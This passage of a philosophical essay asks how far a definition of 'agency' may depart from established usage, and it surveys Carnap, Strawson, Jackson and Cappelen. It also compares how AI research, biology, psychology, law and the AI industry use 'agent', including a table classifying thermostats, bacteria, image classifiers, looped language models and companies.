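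Carnap's similarity requirement is close to Dung's condition. But Carnap thought that explicata could be better or worse for some purpose and that none was the correct one, so he would have seen no point in the metaphysical reading. Carnap and Dung may also differ about priorities. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension and that fruitfulness probably mattered most to Carnap. A theorist who shares that priority makes the new concept as similar to the old one as fruitfulness allows, whereas someone who mainly wants to understand the old concept would make the new one as fruitful as similarity allows. "Proportional" suggests a compromise in which a large enough gain in similarity or fruitfulness can make up for a loss in the other.

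### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that answering a philosophical question about an everyday concept by supplying a scientific concept is "to change the subject". He compared this to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, thinks that readers have reduced this objection to a slogan, and reconstructs the argument behind it. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. Now a physicist proposes to talk about temperature instead. A thermometer shows the plate's temperature, so if Jessica and Luke disagree about it, at least one of them has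 misjudged it. Nobody can restate the puzzle in the new vocabulary. But the physicist's proposal doesn't solve the original puzzle about warmth, because it neither identifies the faulty step in the reasoning nor explains why that step looked sound.

The same thing could easily happen with agency. A woman learns that neurons fire in her brain before her arm goes up, and starts to wonder whether she ever really raises it. An engineer assures her that she is an agent, because an agent is anything that turns inputs into outputs. She can accept that she fits this description, but that doesn't address her worry, because she would fit it even if her arm went up without her raising it.

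Strawson was less dismissive of new concepts that stay close to the old ones. He thought they could help, but only if someone explained exactly how they resemble and differ from the old ones. He also thought that most of the help would come from the explanation itself, and that anyone who could give it already understood the old concept well enough not to need a new one.

Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of using a pocketknife correctly. As Pinder reports, Patrick Maher pointed out that the comparison is weak because the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher does want to understand the everyday concept.

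According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap also replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, so nothing worth keeping is lost when they disappear in a more precise language. This may be true of some problems, but each case needs its own argument. A puzzle that can't be stated in a new vocabulary isn't necessarily confused, since the vocabulary may just lack the words for it.

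Pinder concludes from the exchange that whether it is all right to replace a concept depends on what people wanted to know. The astronomers could replace the everyday concept of a planet because they wanted a principled way to classify what orbits the sun, and weren't trying to resolve a puzzle about planethood. Similarly, a researcher who compares bees with robots can adopt whatever notion of agency best brings out the differences. But Dung also hopes that his notion will help with the question whether some form of agency is enough for moral status. Ethicists were asking that before he proposed his account, so his notion can help them answer it only if it captures what they were asking about, or something they would accept in its place.

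### When a revised concept keeps its topic

Philosophers who revise concepts therefore need some idea of when they are still on the same topic. Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), warned against making a debate easy by definition. Suppose I define a "free action" as one where the agent would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. It follows almost at once that actions can be free even if earlier events determine everything that happens. But I've only drawn out the consequences of my own definition, and people who were worried about free will can reasonably ignore me. Jackson held that people's judgments about possible cases reveal what they are asking about.

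Even so, he didn't demand a perfect match. He thought that the arguments for reconciling freedom with determinism probably fail for free action exactly as ordinary people conceive of it, but that they succeed for a conception close enough to count as a natural extension, which plays the same role when people decide whom to hold responsible. Dung similarly allows a definition of agency to depart from usage if it stays close and serves its purpose.

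Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) is more permissive. He argues that a topic is coarser than the meaning of a word, so the meaning can change while the topic stays the same. His evidence is how we ordinarily report what people say. If two speakers have slightly different standards for "tall" but both call Ahmed tall, we report that they said the same thing about him. A zoologist who counts bacteria as agents and a lawyer who doesn't might likewise be disagreeing about one topic, agency, even though each applies the word to a different range of things.

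Sundell (2020) argues in *Changing the Subject* that this answers Strawson's challenge if it rests on ordinary judgments about when people are on the same topic, but that another version of the challenge survives. Ordinary judgments might not be enough. If a man asks whether his dog loves him and hears a lecture about the dog's hormones, his friends may truthfully report that everyone was discussing whether dogs love their owners, even though no one has answered his question.

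Another proposal is that a revised concept keeps its topic if it keeps its function. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) finds both this proposal and Cappelen's inadequate. *The Old Problem Problem* argues that Strawson's objection still has no fully satisfactory answer after more than sixty years.

So Dung's condition can't rest on an agreed theory of what it takes to stay on topic. A rough substitute is to ask whether the people who raised a question about agents would accept the new definition's answer as an answer to their question, once they understood what had changed. The astronomers who asked whether Eris was a planet accepted the answer the new definition gave them, but the woman with the firing neurons wouldn't accept the engineer's.

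### How far ordinary language binds science

J. L. Austin's "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) defends close attention to ordinary speech in the study of action. In his example, your donkey and your neighbour's graze in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. If you aim at a donkey, fire, and then discover that it was your neighbour's, you shot it by mistake. If you aim at your own donkey, but the animals move as you fire and your neighbour's falls, you shot it by accident. A theorist who classed both as "unintended outcomes" would lose a distinction that matters to what went wrong and that English speakers draw without any theory.

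Austin thought that a distinction that has survived generations of practical use is bound to mark a real difference. But he also thought that superstition and error survive in ordinary speech, and that distinctions that work in daily life may not suit people with wider or more intellectual interests. He therefore treated ordinary language as a starting point that people can add to, improve and replace. Dung's condition fits this attitude well, since it favours established usage unless the advantages of a revision are large enough to justify departing from it.

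The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker are stricter. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they object to scientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. They argue that such words apply to whole human beings and to animals that behave sufficiently like them. Applying them to a brain commits what the book calls the mereological fallacy, which is ascribing to a part what makes sense only for the whole. For Bennett and Hacker, "my brain decided to stand up" is nonsensical rather than false, so no experiment could support it. They allow scientists to give old words new technical senses, but complain that scientists who claim to have done so often draw conclusions that follow only from the old sense.

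In "Philosophy as Naive Anthropology", Daniel Dennett argued that how people use words is an empirical matter, and that Bennett and Hacker had largely consulted their own sense of what it is proper to say. He also thought it a plain fact that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, enough to justify extending the words to them. Extending the words helps scientists explain how a person's abilities arise from parts that have simpler versions of those abilities.

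Dennett seems right that current usage can't fix in advance what scientists may sensibly say. If it could, physicists would have been talking nonsense when they first spoke of splitting the atom. But his reply doesn't answer the complaint about borrowed conclusions. Someone who stretches a word still has to say which of the old conclusions hold. If a region of the brain decides in a stretched sense, it doesn't follow that the region has reasons or that anyone could blame it. Someone who calls a program an agent because its goals are a convenient way to predict its moves can't infer from this that the program is responsible for what it does.

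### Cases, consequences and purposes

A definition can be faithful to usage in different ways. It might cover the same cases, so that people, cats and spiders are still agents and tables still aren't. It might preserve what follows from being an agent, for example that an agent can try and fail. Or it might preserve the notion's purpose, such as telling people which things they can predict by asking what goals those things have.

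A similar split runs through the debate about Carnap's similarity requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, readers have taken similarity to mean that the old and new concepts largely cover the same things. Nelson Goodman wanted a whole set of new concepts to match the relations among the old ones. W. V. Quine cared about purposes, and his example was the ordered pair. Mathematicians need pairs in which order matters, and all that they require of them is that

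(x, y) = (z, w) exactly when x = z and y = w.

Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, which identifies the pair (x, y) with the set {{x}, {x, y}}, meets this requirement. Hardly anyone who had talked about ordered pairs had such a set in mind, but for Quine this didn't matter, because the definition does everything mathematicians wanted from pairs.

A definition of agency often cannot preserve everything about established usage. Suppose people have only ever called humans and animals agents. A definition that covered only humans and animals would get every familiar case right. But if people use the concept to decide which things' behavior to predict from their goals, a robot that chased them around corners and waited for them outside would belong with dogs rather than with flying balls. To preserve the concept's purpose, the definition would have to include the robot.

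Preserving the usual consequences of being an agent can mean excluding something we would usually call an agent. If being an agent implies being able to answer for what one does, cats are not agents. Anyone who is sure that a cat stalking a bird is an agent must give up that inference or restrict it to more sophisticated agents.

The consequences of calling something an agent can also conflict with the purpose of calling it one. When we learn that a person freely chose to do some damage, we usually shift at least some of the blame to them from whoever employed or equipped them. A company's purchasing program might cancel a thousand orders, and engineers might class the program as an agent because this helps them predict what it will do next. If we then drew the usual inference about blame, the company could escape some of it merely because its engineers had found a good way to predict their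 software. The engineers can still class the program as an agent, but they should not infer from this that the company is less to blame.

Dung's reason for his condition suggests that a notion's purpose matters most, since he worries that a revised notion will no longer explain what the original was meant to explain. But people seldom say what a notion is for, so we have to infer it from the cases they apply it to and the conclusions they draw. A theorist who disregards both can end up attributing to the notion whatever purpose suits her theory.

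### Two revisions

Under one proposed definition, only beings that reflect on their reasons are agents. Normal adults qualify, but cats, spiders and infants don't. One attraction of this definition is that nearly every agent can answer for what it does. But people could no longer explain the cat's creeping through the grass as something it did in order to catch the bird, at least if that explanation implies agency. The greatest loss is the contrast between systems, because the cat and the scarlet gilia are both classed as non-agents and the definition doesn't capture the difference between them.

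As it stands, the proposal also sorts only beings, not the movements within a life, so it doesn't explain why the patient's kick was an action and the knee jerk wasn't. Its defender could add that an action is something a being does because it has reflected, but then a woman who catches a falling cup without thinking hasn't acted. The defender could instead require only that she be able to reflect on the catch and endorse it afterwards. The catch would then count as an action, but so would a sneeze, which she can also endorse, so the defender needs some further difference between the two. All these versions still exclude the cat.

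Requiring reflection for agency would make up for these losses only if the cat's stalking had more in common with the flower's change of colour than with a human hunt, and psychologists could explain more by classifying behaviour that way. Even if the capacity to reason transforms everything else a creature does, as a defender might argue, we could call such creatures "reflective agents" and still count the cat as an agent. Dung does something similar when he treats reflection on one's reasons as part of the richest form of agency but doesn't require it of all agents. The losses should therefore be weighed only against what the revision offers beyond what the adjective would provide.

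The opposite proposal is that anything that turns inputs into outputs is an agent. This definition includes all the familiar agents, such as people, cats and spiders, but it also includes much else. A pocket calculator qualifies because it turns keystrokes into sums. The scarlet gilia qualifies too, if the season's conditions prompt its change of colour. Even the reflex pathway in the patient's leg qualifies, with the tap as its input and the swing as its output. Almost everything that behaves would be an agent, so the distinction between behaving and being an agent would nearly disappear. Being an agent would also no longer imply having goals or being able to try and fail.

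The proposal gives engineers the same generality as the AI textbook's definition, but the word "system" already provides that, so this benefit doesn't justify redefining "agent". To justify the change, someone would have to show that the difference between acting and merely behaving explains nothing in psychology, law or daily life, as a determined behaviourist believes. They would also need some interesting general truths about everything that turns inputs into outputs, and a reason to state them in terms of agency.

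As general definitions of agency, both proposals fail Dung's condition on present evidence. The broader one does more harm, because the narrower one still distinguishes beings that reflect from everything else. Either can still be harmless as a technical term. Pinder distinguishes replacing a concept from introducing a new one beside it, and engineers who use "agent" in the broad sense within their own models can keep the ordinary notion for other occasions. But when a new concept uses the old word, it is easy to slip from one concept to the other in the middle of an argument. Carnap's example carries less of this risk, because "piscis" doesn't look like "fish".

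### Whether "proportional" can be made precise

Dung doesn't say how to measure advantages or departures. One could try to write the condition as a sum. For each virtue *i* other than faithfulness, let *gᵢ* be the amount by which a revision improves on the established notion, and *wᵢ* the importance of that virtue. Let *L* be the revision's departure from usage, and *w* the importance of staying faithful. The departure would then be proportional if

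*w₁g₁* + *w₂g₂* + … > *wL*.

The formula is useful mainly because it shows that we lack a settled way to calculate *L*. We might count the things that a revision reclassifies. If we count individual organisms, the result depends almost entirely on whether bacteria are reclassified. If we count kinds, it depends on how finely we divide them. If we count how often people talk about something, cats matter far more than slime moulds.

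The gains are no easier to measure. Carnap judged fruitfulness by the number of general statements that a concept makes possible, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, trivial changes to a single law produce endlessly many statements. For exactness, Carnap favoured Arne Naess's comparison. Roughly, one expression is more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's interpretations and no new ones. This doesn't show how much more precise one expression is, and it can't rank two expressions when each allows an interpretation that the other excludes.

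Some definitions can be compared without putting numbers on their virtues. If two definitions explain equally well and match in their other virtues, the one that departs less from established usage is better. A departure that brings no advantage is never justified, however little weight usage has. An advantage doesn't count if people could get it by coining a new term or adding an adjective. Reversing a settled judgment takes more justification than deciding an open case. These rules are enough to reject the two proposals above.

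They aren't enough to decide between more similar definitions, such as a minimal notion of agency that requires metabolism and one that doesn't. A biologist who studies how life began may care a great deal about whether something sustains itself, whereas someone comparing AI systems needs a notion that at least some of them could satisfy. The two would weight the formula differently because they want the concept for different purposes, and better measurements wouldn't remove that disagreement.

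The biologist and the AI researcher also need a common language for their argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Howard Stein pointed out that people have to judge whether one explicatum is better than another in a language that belongs to neither. If the biologist insists on using "agent" in her sense, a robot without a metabolism is ruled out before the argument starts. She and the AI researcher will have to describe the robot in words they both already understand, and ask whether it is trying to do anything.

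## Whose usage counts when everyday speech, philosophy and the sciences disagree

Dung's condition groups science, philosophy and everyday talk together, but the three differ over what counts as an agent. A lawyer would call a company that sells flats on an owner's behalf an agent, but would never call a bacterium one. Many biologists would call the bacterium an agent but not the company. Everyday speech also may not have a usage of "agency" that a definition could follow.

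### Whether there is an everyday usage to follow

Pamela Hieronymi opens her chapter on agency and responsibility in Ferrero's handbook by calling "agency" a term of art, a word that specialists use in their own sense. The word's history supports her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest known English use of "agent" is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter. Anscombe's main work on action doesn't contain the word "agency", and Davidson used it only occasionally. A search of philosophical titles found "agency" about a ninth as often as "action" from 1960 to 1989 (75 titles against 678), and about half as often from 1990 to 2014 (597 against 1,230).

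In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) argues that people have many ideas about freedom and knowledge before they study philosophy, but few, if any, about intentional agency as such. The intentional agents they think about are usually also persons or moral agents, and people notice those features instead. She grants that the category does little to shape everyday thought and isn't prominent in science or law either, but defends it on the grounds that philosophers rely on it. When they ask what makes an agent free or morally responsible, they presuppose that some agents are neither, such as young children, sophisticated animals and adults acting under duress.

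If only philosophers have the concept, Dung's condition is much weaker. There would be no everyday usage for a definition to depart from, and philosophers would be checking their definitions only against one another's usage.

People can draw a distinction without having a word for it. Speakers who don't know the word "noun" still never put "the" in front of "went", and a linguist whose definition made "went" a noun would be wrong about how they speak. Similarly, people ask "What did you do?" in some cases and "What happened to you?" in others, and they say that someone tried to catch a cup or knocked it over on purpose. A mother who asks whether her son pushed his sister or just fell against her wants to know whether he acted. A definition of agency that classed the fall with the push would conflict with her usage, even if she had never heard the word "agency".

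This reply works better for some cases than for others, because the everyday words don't all apply to the same cases. People say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, but nobody asks whether it turned on the heating on purpose. Davidson's man who mistook his coffee for tea did spill the coffee, though he didn't try to and didn't do it on purpose. Everyday usage is consistent about the kick and the knee jerk, and a definition that got those wrong would be hard to defend. It is much less help with the cases in between.

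They also describe events more readily than kinds of being, so they fit the contrast within a life better than the contrast between systems. The English word "who" perhaps comes closest to marking the contrast between systems. "The cat" is a sensible answer to "Who ate the fish?", but "the wind" is an odd answer to "Who broke the window?". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sims argued in 2019 that a simple mind-reading mechanism disposes people to treat agents as a distinct kind of thing, and that the mature concept of an agent refers to whatever this disposition picks out. If Sims is right, people do have a usage that bears on the contrast between systems, but it lies more in how they treat things than in what they call them.

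The term-of-art objection is therefore half right. Everyday speech puts firm limits on how a definition can treat pushes, falls and sleeping arms, but much looser limits on how it can treat bacteria and software. Specialists discuss these last two cases at length but disagree with each other.

### What specialists mean by "agent"

Russell and Norvig's AI textbook counts anything that turns percepts into actions as an agent, and sorts agents into five kinds. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) illustrates most of them with household machines and robot taxis. A thermostat is a simple reflex agent, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it currently senses. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been is a model-based agent. A robot taxi that searches for a route that arrives on time is goal-based, and one that also weighs time,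 cost and comfort is utility-based. The fifth kind is an agent that learns. The textbook's examples also include a system that categorises satellite images, with pixels as its percepts and the labels it displays as its actions.

The same textbook also contains a more demanding description. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) cites the textbook for the idea that an AI agent operates autonomously, persists over time, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. A thermostat does few of these things. Anyone who appeals to "the AI definition" therefore has to say which description they mean.

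Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a stricter test in "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (1996). They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it senses later. A payroll program fails because the cheques it prints don't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. A thermostat passes because the heating it controls changes the temperature it measures next.

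In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever does the learning. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. It gradually learns to choose so that the expected value of

*G* = *R₁* + *γR₂* + *γ²R₃* + …

is as large as possible, where *R₁*, *R₂* and so on are the coming rewards, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, require an agent to have goals concerning the state of its environment, to sense that state to some extent, and to be able to affect it. As Bent notes, they also think it should learn from its own experience, which the thermostat doesn't do.

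The designers, however, choose the reward. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports a talk by Clémence Bergerot at a May 2026 symposium held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO. She found rudimentary versions of several marks of agency in reinforcement learning, but thought them limited because people set the system's goals and its architecture fixes the boundary between agent and environment. Patrick Butlin, by contrast, argues that reinforcement learning can produce genuine agency.

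Biologists who write about agency usually mean a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that every organism has, with or without a nervous system. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé write in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) that there is "no life without agency". Soto and Sonnenschein conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) that any agency machines seem to express is really that of the people who made them. But biologists don't all share one concept of agency. Moss, in *Concepts of Agency* (2024), describes how the philosopher Samir Okasha arranges the possible concepts between two extremes: at one, an agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal, and at the other, its activity must express a prior intention. Michael Levin has even suggested that memories can be agents, since a traumatic memory can preserve itself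 in a brain despite the person's efforts to suppress it.

Psychologists took the adjective "agentic" largely from Albert Bandura. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces this use to a 1986 book in which Bandura applied the word to people's capacity to act intentionally, make decisions and control their surroundings. A bacterium would not be agentic in this sense.

The law uses "agency" in yet another sense. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American summary of the common law, which defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one, the principal, agrees that the other shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. An estate agent is an agent in this sense even while asleep, but a cat never is, however purposefully it hunts, because it can't agree to represent anybody. Economists use "principal" and "agent" for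 a wider range of cases in which one party delegates work to another.

The newest usage comes from the AI industry. Kolt begins with OpenAI's January 2025 release of Operator, a program that used a web browser to order groceries and book flights. He calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and AI agents "autopilots", which carry out tasks for their users. Companies' definitions vary. The AI company Anthropic reserves "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use, whereas LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow.

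Both definitions describe a language model inside a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by a loop in which the system gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts a model that maps prompts to responses and keeps no record between them with an agent that embeds the same model in a persistent loop. In this usage, a model alone isn't an agent, but engineers can make it part of one without changing it. Yet the glossary of *Risks and Controls* also defines agency as a capacity to act purposefully that includes forming intentions, and a philosopher would ask whether running the loop amounts to forming an intention.

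The table applies these usages to five cases. An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as showing a cat or a dog. Some of the answers are inferences from the wording of a definition, because specialists in that field rarely discuss the case, as with thermostats in law.

| Usage | Thermostat | Bacterium | Image classifier | Language model with tools, run in a loop | Company |
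|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI textbook, broad definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, taken as one system |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes | No, its labels don't affect what it receives next | Yes, if an assigned task can be its own agenda | Probably |
| Reinforcement learning | No, it doesn't learn | Only if it learns from reward | No, if it learns only from labelled examples | Yes while it learns from reward, unclear afterwards | Only in a model that treats it as one learner |
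| Biology | No | Yes | No | No | No, it is not an organism |
| Psychology, following Bandura | No | No | No | Disputed | Only through its members |
| Common law | No | No | No | No, it is not a legal person | Yes, when it acts for a principal |
| AI industry | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Standard theory in philosophy | No, on most views | No, on most views | No, on most views | Only if its beliefs, desires or intentions cause what it does | Disputed |

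Each of the five is an agent in at least one usage and not in another. Some of these differences arise because "agent", like "bank", has more than one meaning. The lawyer who calls a company an agent and the biologist who doesn't are answering different questions. Kolt can still apply agency law to AI agents by analogy, because delegating a task raises similar problems whoever the delegate is. He imagines a user who tells a program to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can't watch everything the program does and hasn't said which methods are off limits. An owner faces the same difficulties with an estate agent, and Kolt can learn from how the law handles them without showing that the program consented to anything.

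Other disagreements in the table are real. The biologist and the AI researcher are both trying to describe the bacterium and the language model, and each would dispute the other's answers.

The vocabulary can also mislead readers about where people disagree. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, writes that not every system that acts is an agent, which sounds like a contradiction to a philosopher who defines an agent as a thing that can act. But he uses "action" for a discrete operation, such as sending a message or moving a robot arm, and "behavior" for how a system organises such operations around an aim, which includes waiting and deliberately holding back. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) likewise reserves "AI agent behavior" for goal-directed action that unfolds over time and adapts to feedback. This roughly reverses the usual terms, since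 a philosopher would say that a script merely behaves, while Dias Ferreira says that it merely acts. Whether a definition is faithful to a usage therefore depends on which cases the users distinguish, and comparing their words alone can give the wrong answer.

### Complaints about stretching the word

Many specialists are unhappy with how their own field uses "agent". Bent describes two papers from one AI conference that both had "agents" in their titles. In one, the agents were language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while in the other they were learners trained through reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Researchers who build tests for "agents" can't easily compare results if they disagree about what they are testing, and Bent worries that officials will write the confusion into policy. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already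 warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

As a remedy, Bent proposes minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Basic chatbots and models without memory don't meet these requirements. Neither does a thermostat, which is the textbook's example of the simplest agent. Bent calls the property these requirements define "agenticness" and avoids "agency" because of its philosophical weight.

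While Bent objects to using one word for many things, Botti thinks "agentic AI" is often just a new name for what researchers have called intelligent agents for decades, and that people who adopt the new name tend to overlook the old results. Both can be right. Either way, engineers' current usage is weak evidence about what agency is, since the engineers themselves don't regard it as settled.

Van Lier makes a philosophical version of the complaint in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023). She criticises a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, on which an agent is a system within an environment that initiates a change in it, produces an effect or exerts power on it. They accept that this definition does not distinguish a human being, whom they call Jan, from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that calling something an agent then explains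 no more than calling it a cause or a force. Floridi can still distinguish Jan from the earthquake by calling Jan a rational or moral agent, but the distinction then comes entirely from the adjective.

Van Lier would rather have AI researchers use "agent" as philosophers do, for something that things can be "up to". Her example is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs chemical experiments and a robot carries them out. By Floridi's definition, the laboratory is an agent, and so is any automatic machine. On the narrower notion, people have to ask whether the laboratory settles anything for itself or just automates more of the routine than earlier machines did. Van Lier doesn't answer this question, but she thinks the narrower notion is more useful because it raises it.

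Van Lier's own account of "up to" is less convincing. She borrows a phrase from Edmund Husserl and says that an agent's behaviour shows "indeterminate determinability", meaning it follows stable patterns but can always diverge from them. A loaded die also follows a stable pattern and sometimes diverges from it. Van Lier could reply that the die has no personal history and doesn't settle how it lands, but then "settling" is what makes something an agent, and the unpredictability adds little. She concedes that chatbots, which choose words partly at random, might or might not meet her description.

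She argued that language models were at most components of a "collaborative agent", because they needed a person to supply the prompt and correct the text. By 2026, according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, systems could carry out multi-step workflows without human guidance at each step. Her argument is now dated, but her case for a narrower word doesn't depend on it.

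The IVADO symposium brought philosophers and AI researchers together to ask whether they mean the same thing by "agency". Facal reports that Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre thought they do not, because philosophers expect an agent to pursue its own ends, while computer scientists require only that it pursue ends someone has given it. He thought that calling both "agents" invites confusion about trust and responsibility. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so aren't agents in any meaningful sense. Dominic Martin thought the threshold for agency might be lower than people often assume. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose goals also depend heavily on biology and upbringing. The participants did not agree on a definition.

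Biologists have disagreed more sharply about agency. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) examine the claim that evolutionary biologists should study the agency of organisms as an important phenomenon in its own right. They report that its supporters think neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. They find this view theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept that people traditionally use to talk about human behaviour, and that extending it to all life risks implying a kind of hidden self-awareness.

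Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof, but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a more modest use of the idea. Explanations that cite an organism's goals can be shorter and easier than ones that trace every step, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they also leave things out. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), anyone who attributes agency to a living thing should specify which interventions would support or undermine the attribution.

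DiFrisco and Gawne's critique is strongest against the idea that agency explains what mechanisms can't. It doesn't show that bacteria are not agents. A full account of a person's nerves and muscles might explain every movement in a kick, and the kick would still be an action. But the critique matters if defining agency has a practical purpose, because biologists have little reason to apply the word to every organism if doing so gives them no new results.

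### Letting the experts decide

One response to this disagreement is to defer to experts. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elms because he relied on people who could tell them apart. If ordinary speakers are similarly willing to let experts correct their use of "agent", or of "decide" and "try", then scientists may discover that the words apply more widely than anyone supposed.

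Biologists write that plants choose, bacteria communicate and neurons anticipate rewards. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor argues that scientists often mean such statements literally and that many of them may be true. On her view, humans were the first case people knew, but that doesn't fix what the words refer to. Bennett and Hacker would call at least some of these statements nonsense, and others treat them as metaphor or as technical vocabulary that only looks psychological.

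Her most interesting evidence comes from mathematical models. Psychologists model a quick choice between two options as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. If *x* is the balance of the evidence at a given moment, it changes by

*dx* = *v dt* + *s dW*.

Here *v* is the rate at which the evidence favours one option, *dW* is random noise, and *s* is its strength. The person chooses when *x* reaches an upper or a lower boundary. If the evidence is weak, *v* is small, so *x* takes longer to reach a boundary and more often reaches the wrong one. The model fits how people perform when they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and researchers have found that it also fits fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of a smell. Figdor concludes that "decide" refers to the process the model describes, and that flies therefore decide in the same sense as people do.

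But the equation also describes a grain of pollen that drifts down a stream while molecules knock it about, and nobody thinks the grain decides which bank to land on. Figdor can reply that in the fly, unlike in the grain, *x* stands for evidence and guides what the animal does next. That seems a good answer, but it means a shared equation isn't enough to extend a psychological word to a new case. Scientists also have to show that the equation's terms stand for the right things in that case.

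Figdor's argument concerns psychological words like "decide" and "prefer", so extending it to "agent" takes a further step. She is willing to apply these words to neurons. If neurons literally decide, and whatever decides is an agent, then a person who kicks a ball contains billions of agents. A definition of agency would then have to explain why the kick is the person's action and not the neurons'.

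Even if experts can extend a word's literal use to new cases, we still have to decide which experts to defer to. Putnam could defer to botanists because they knew more than he did about the trees he was already talking about. AI engineers know far more than anyone else about how their programs work, but when they call a program an agent in the textbook's sense, they haven't discovered that it has purposes of its own. Deferring to biologists also can't settle whether bacteria are agents, because biologists disagree about it.

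### Keeping only what all the usages share

If a definition instead included only the things that every usage counts as agents, it would include nothing. The law counts only persons as agents, and the industry's "AI agents" are software without legal personhood.

Looking for conditions that the usages share is more promising. With the legal sense set aside, most of the definitions mention something that responds to its surroundings and affects them in pursuit of a goal. But they share this condition only because "goal" can mean a temperature setting, a reward that an engineer chose, an organism's survival or a person's reason for acting. If a temperature setting is enough, a thermostat is an agent and the definition loses most of the contrast between behaving and acting. A definition that requires more than that excludes some of the usages, so the condition is no longer shared.

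O'Brien describes a related problem, which is that a category that includes both insects and adults who make long-term plans and weigh moral reasons supports few interesting generalisations. She considers a bee that keeps trying to fly to nectar it can't reach, whatever evidence it receives of the barrier in its way. If we call both the bee and a moral philosopher intentional agents, we learn little about what either can do or what anyone owes them, and we would need narrower categories to find out.

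### Splitting the word

At the symposium, Sebo proposed asking which level of agency matters for a given moral question, instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. In Facal's summary, the first of Sebo's three levels, minimal agency, consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. Bent's term "agenticness" has a similar purpose, since it gives engineers a word they can define as they like.

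Separating the senses of "agent" exposes disputes that are only verbal. David Chalmers has suggested testing for such disputes by barring the contested word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. If a lawyer and a biologist can't say "agent", they have nothing left to argue about. Cossette-Lefebvre and an engineer might also find that they agree about where a program's goals came from. But Hattiangadi and someone who believes that language models have intentions would still disagree, because their dispute is not about the word "agent".

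One drawback is that people go on using the old word. Laws, contracts and product names already contain "agent", and few readers will check which of several senses an author means. Tegan Maharaj suggested at the symposium that researchers state how they define and measure such terms, which is less ambitious and perhaps more likely to happen.

More seriously, a list of senses doesn't explain how they are related. Sebo's levels build on one another, and many people think that cats, infants and adults share something important that thermostats lack. Anyone who splits the word still has to explain what that is, which wouldn't be necessary if minimal and rational agency were as unrelated as river banks and savings banks.

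### Letting each usage supply one dimension

The remaining option treats the usages as partial descriptions of one complicated thing. Biologists emphasise that an agent's activity comes from within, and reinforcement learning researchers emphasise that it learns from consequences. Psychologists emphasise that it controls what it does, and philosophers emphasise that it acts on reasons. A definition could place systems on a separate scale for each of these features, giving every system a profile. Dung's account has this general form. Bent's does too, although a system must meet her minimum requirements before she places it on any scale. Her scales cover interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, complexity of goals and coherence over time.

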